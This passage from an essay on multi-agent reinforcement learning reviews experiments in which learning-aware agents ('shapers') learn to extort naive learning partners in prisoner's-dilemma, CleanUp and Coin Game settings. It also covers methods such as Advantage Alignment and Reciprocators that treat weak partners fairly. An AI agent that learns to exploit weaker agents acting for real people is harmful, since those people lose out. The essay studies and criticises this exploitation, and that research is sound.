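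The same two terms explain why pairs of LOLA agents cooperate when they look a few updates ahead but end up with low payoffs when they look many updates ahead, such as 20. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's current policy. After one or two simulated updates, this learner still plays much like the actual partner, so the agent takes into account that the partner extorts too. After 20 updates, the simulated learner plays very differently from the partner, and only the incentive to extort is left.

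To confirm this, Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy trained with 20 steps of look-ahead and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy extorted the learner, so the LOLA pair's low payoffs came from both agents trying to extort each other, not from unconditional defection. Adding the ordinary payoff gradient to the update improved the pair's results. Looking further ahead therefore doesn't make a shaper more likely to pass the symmetry test if its model of its partner is wrong.

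### Larger agents and a shared river

Meulemans and colleagues repeated the experiment with recurrent neural networks, which can remember a long series of games. Each series had 20 episodes of ten rounds, and three-quarters of the partners in the mixed group were naive. Although nobody told the learning-aware agents which kind of partner they had, they learned to cooperate with each other and extort the naive learners. In a separate run with only naive partners, there was little defection early in a series, and the shaper exploited the learner towards the end.

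The training method mattered a great deal. The same networks trained with the M-FOS update ended up defecting against each other, probably because that update gives too much weight to the current episode when the learner averages over many games. But when one agent used the new method and the other used M-FOS, the first, which was the better shaper, led the second to cooperate, and both averaged about 0.85 out of a possible 1.

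The result is less clear-cut in CleanUp-lite, a game on a small grid where two agents collect apples that grow only if someone keeps a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent would rather leave it to the other. Either agent can also "zap" the other, freezing it for five time steps. Learning-aware agents got their naive partners to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping. The naive agents still earned more than they did with partners trained by other methods, because the river was cleaner and there were more apples. Two learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more evenly.

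The naive agent thus does more than its share of the unpaid work but still gains from having this partner. That would count as an improvement if the baseline is one of the other trained partners, though the result doesn't show how the naive agent would have done with another naive agent. The symmetry test uses a different baseline, in which the naive agent could have pushed back and would probably have had to clean less.

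### Adapting within a single game

Meulemans and colleagues treat naive and learning-aware agents as separate kinds, with one updating much faster than the other. Weis and colleagues showed that one agent can be both. Their agents were neural networks that remembered every earlier round of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The agents played half of their training games with another learning agent and half with fixed strategies, each defined by five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. They weren't told which they were facing. In ten runs with different random seeds, the agents came to cooperate.

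Weis and colleagues then took the process apart:

1. They trained an agent against the fixed strategies only. It learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and respond to it, without any change to the network's weights.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts within a game will adapt to an extortioner too.
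3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each made the other more cooperative within a game, and further training reinforced the change.

Each agent learns quickly within a game, which lets others extort it, and slowly across games, which lets it learn to extort others. Mutual extortion among equals therefore doesn't require a separate class of naive learners.

The agents ended up defecting instead of cooperating under either of two changes to the training. One change removed the fixed strategies, so the agents had no reason to learn to adapt within a game. In the other, the agents were told at the start of each game which fixed strategy they faced, or that their partner was another learner. An agent with this information doesn't need to watch its partner and adapt, so the partner has less opportunity to influence it.

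Pairs of extortioners don't always settle into cooperation. Weis and colleagues used two training algorithms, one that plans with a learned model of the game and a standard one that has no such model. With the standard algorithm, pairs of extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into defection.

### Does the fault lie in unequal ability?

Extortion may be a passing stage of learning that ends when both sides can extort. Evolutionary research gives this some support. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) modelled populations in which successful strategies spread. Extortioners could establish themselves among constant defectors without lowering their own payoffs, and more generous strategies then did better than the extortioners. In large populations, extortion was a temporary stage on the way to generosity. Removing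 all strategies close to extortion from the model lowered average payoffs at every population size. In very small populations, however, extortion could persist, because doing better than one's immediate partner matters more there.

The inequality between a shaper and a naive learner is often one of position more than of skill, so the remedy on this view, giving the learner the ability to shape back, may not be enough. In the experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues, shaper and learner were copies of the same language model, and the shaper could plan over several of the learner's updates only because it updated less often. Whether an agent counts as naive therefore depends partly on its opponent. Meulemans and colleagues expect that their agents would likewise extort LOLA agents, which are shapers themselves but learn on the faster timescale.

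Unequal foresight doesn't always lead to exploitation. A well-chosen look-ahead let one of Hutter's LOLA agents win at Chicken, but in the prisoner's dilemma, agents with look-ahead steps of 1 and 3 each scored about 29.5, close to the 30 they would get from mutual cooperation.

A strong agent can treat a weak one fairly, which is the main objection to blaming exploitation on inequality. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a shaping method that builds reciprocity into the update. The agent becomes more likely to choose actions that help the other player if past play has gone better than expected for the agent, and less likely if it has gone worse. Duque and colleagues entered the trained agents in a tournament in the Coin Game, where a player who takes the other's coins gains a little and the other loses more. One entrant always cooperated,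 so anyone could exploit it.

| Partner of the unconditional cooperator | Partner's average return | Cooperator's average return |
|---|---|---|
| Another unconditional cooperator | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Advantage Alignment | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| M-FOS | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Constant defector | 0.63 | −0.27 |

Against the cooperator, the Advantage Alignment agent could have nearly doubled its return by always defecting, but it left the cooperator almost as well off as another cooperator would have. It was also hard to exploit, averaging −0.08 against the constant defector, while M-FOS averaged −0.42. M-FOS took far more from the cooperator than Advantage Alignment did but earned slightly less.

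The difference was smaller in a negotiation game. Two unconditional cooperators earned 0.50 each in the same tournament. When a cooperator was paired with an Advantage Alignment agent, the cooperator earned 0.39 and the agent earned 0.44. When it was paired with an ordinary reinforcement learner, the cooperator earned 0.25 and the learner earned 0.53.

All the policies in the tournament were frozen, so no partner learned during a match. The results show how a trained agent treats a weak partner, not how it would steer one that was still learning. The fair treatment may also be a habit carried over from training with other agents that retaliate. An agent that kept training against the unconditional cooperator might well learn that defecting brings a higher reward.

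Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, tested a similar idea with partners that do learn. Their agents, called *Reciprocators*, keep a running balance of how much the other agent has helped or harmed them, minus how much they have helped or harmed it. Their extra reward is this balance multiplied by the effect of their next action on the other agent. They therefore gain by returning help for help and harm for harm, and the incentive fades as the balance approaches zero. Zhou and colleagues report that Reciprocators led naive learners into behaviour that benefited both, and resisted exploitation by more sophisticated shapers. A one-sided ability to shape thus doesn't have to end in exploitation, although the designer has to add a reward that makes the agent less purely self-interested.

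Equal power to extort does not justify extortion. If two neighbours can each burn down the other's house, neither is entitled to demand protection money. Their equality may usefully deter both of them, but the demand would be just as wrong if one of them made it. Equals can also harm each other, as when two drivers both refuse to swerve and crash.

Describing extortion as a passing stage also overlooks the naive learners, for whom it doesn't end. In the mixed groups, learning-aware agents stop extorting each other but continue to extort the naive learners, whose presence keeps the learning-aware agents out of mutual defection. This objection is serious if the naive learners act for real people. It is weaker in a simulation, and the training by Weis and colleagues suggests that designers can avoid much of the problem by using fixed random strategies, which have no learning to exploit.

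Inequality therefore explains why a shaper can exploit a learner, but it doesn't excuse the exploitation. Making the learner more capable is still often the best protection, particularly if nobody can change how the shaper behaves.

### When the shaper can't tell whom it is facing

A shaper that doesn't know whether its partner is naive has a selfish reason to treat it fairly. Suppose, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that a shaper must choose between tit-for-tat and fixed χ = 3 extortion before it meets its partner. A share $n$ of possible partners are naive and will learn to cooperate with either strategy. The rest cooperate with tit-for-tat but defect permanently against an extortioner. Tit-for-tat earns 3 with everyone in the long run, so extortion pays only if

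$$3.73\,n+1\,(1-n)>3,$$

which requires $n$ to be above 11/15, or about 73 per cent. For other extortion factors, the threshold is $(2+3\chi)/(5\chi)$. It falls towards 60 per cent as χ grows but never reaches it. If at least two-fifths of the partners refuse to be extorted, no extortion factor is worth choosing, and the naive learners benefit from the others' resistance without having to resist themselves.

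This protection lasts only as long as the shaper doesn't know what kind of learner it faces. The agents in both sets of experiments began without knowing this, but they could learn it from their partner's moves. Those trained by Meulemans and colleagues learned it well enough to extort the naive learners and cooperate with the rest. A naive learner's responses reveal what it is, so hiding its identity at the start of a long interaction gives it little protection. It is safer in short interactions, or if the shaper has to commit to a strategy before seeing any response.

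Labelling every agent openly isn't clearly an improvement. The agents in Weis and colleagues' experiments stopped cooperating with each other when they knew from the start what kind of agent they were facing. If a label marked a learner as naive, a shaper wouldn't have to discover that for itself. The learner's owner would do better to replace it with an unyielding one that insists on equal terms. The shaper would then have to count it among the partners that refuse.
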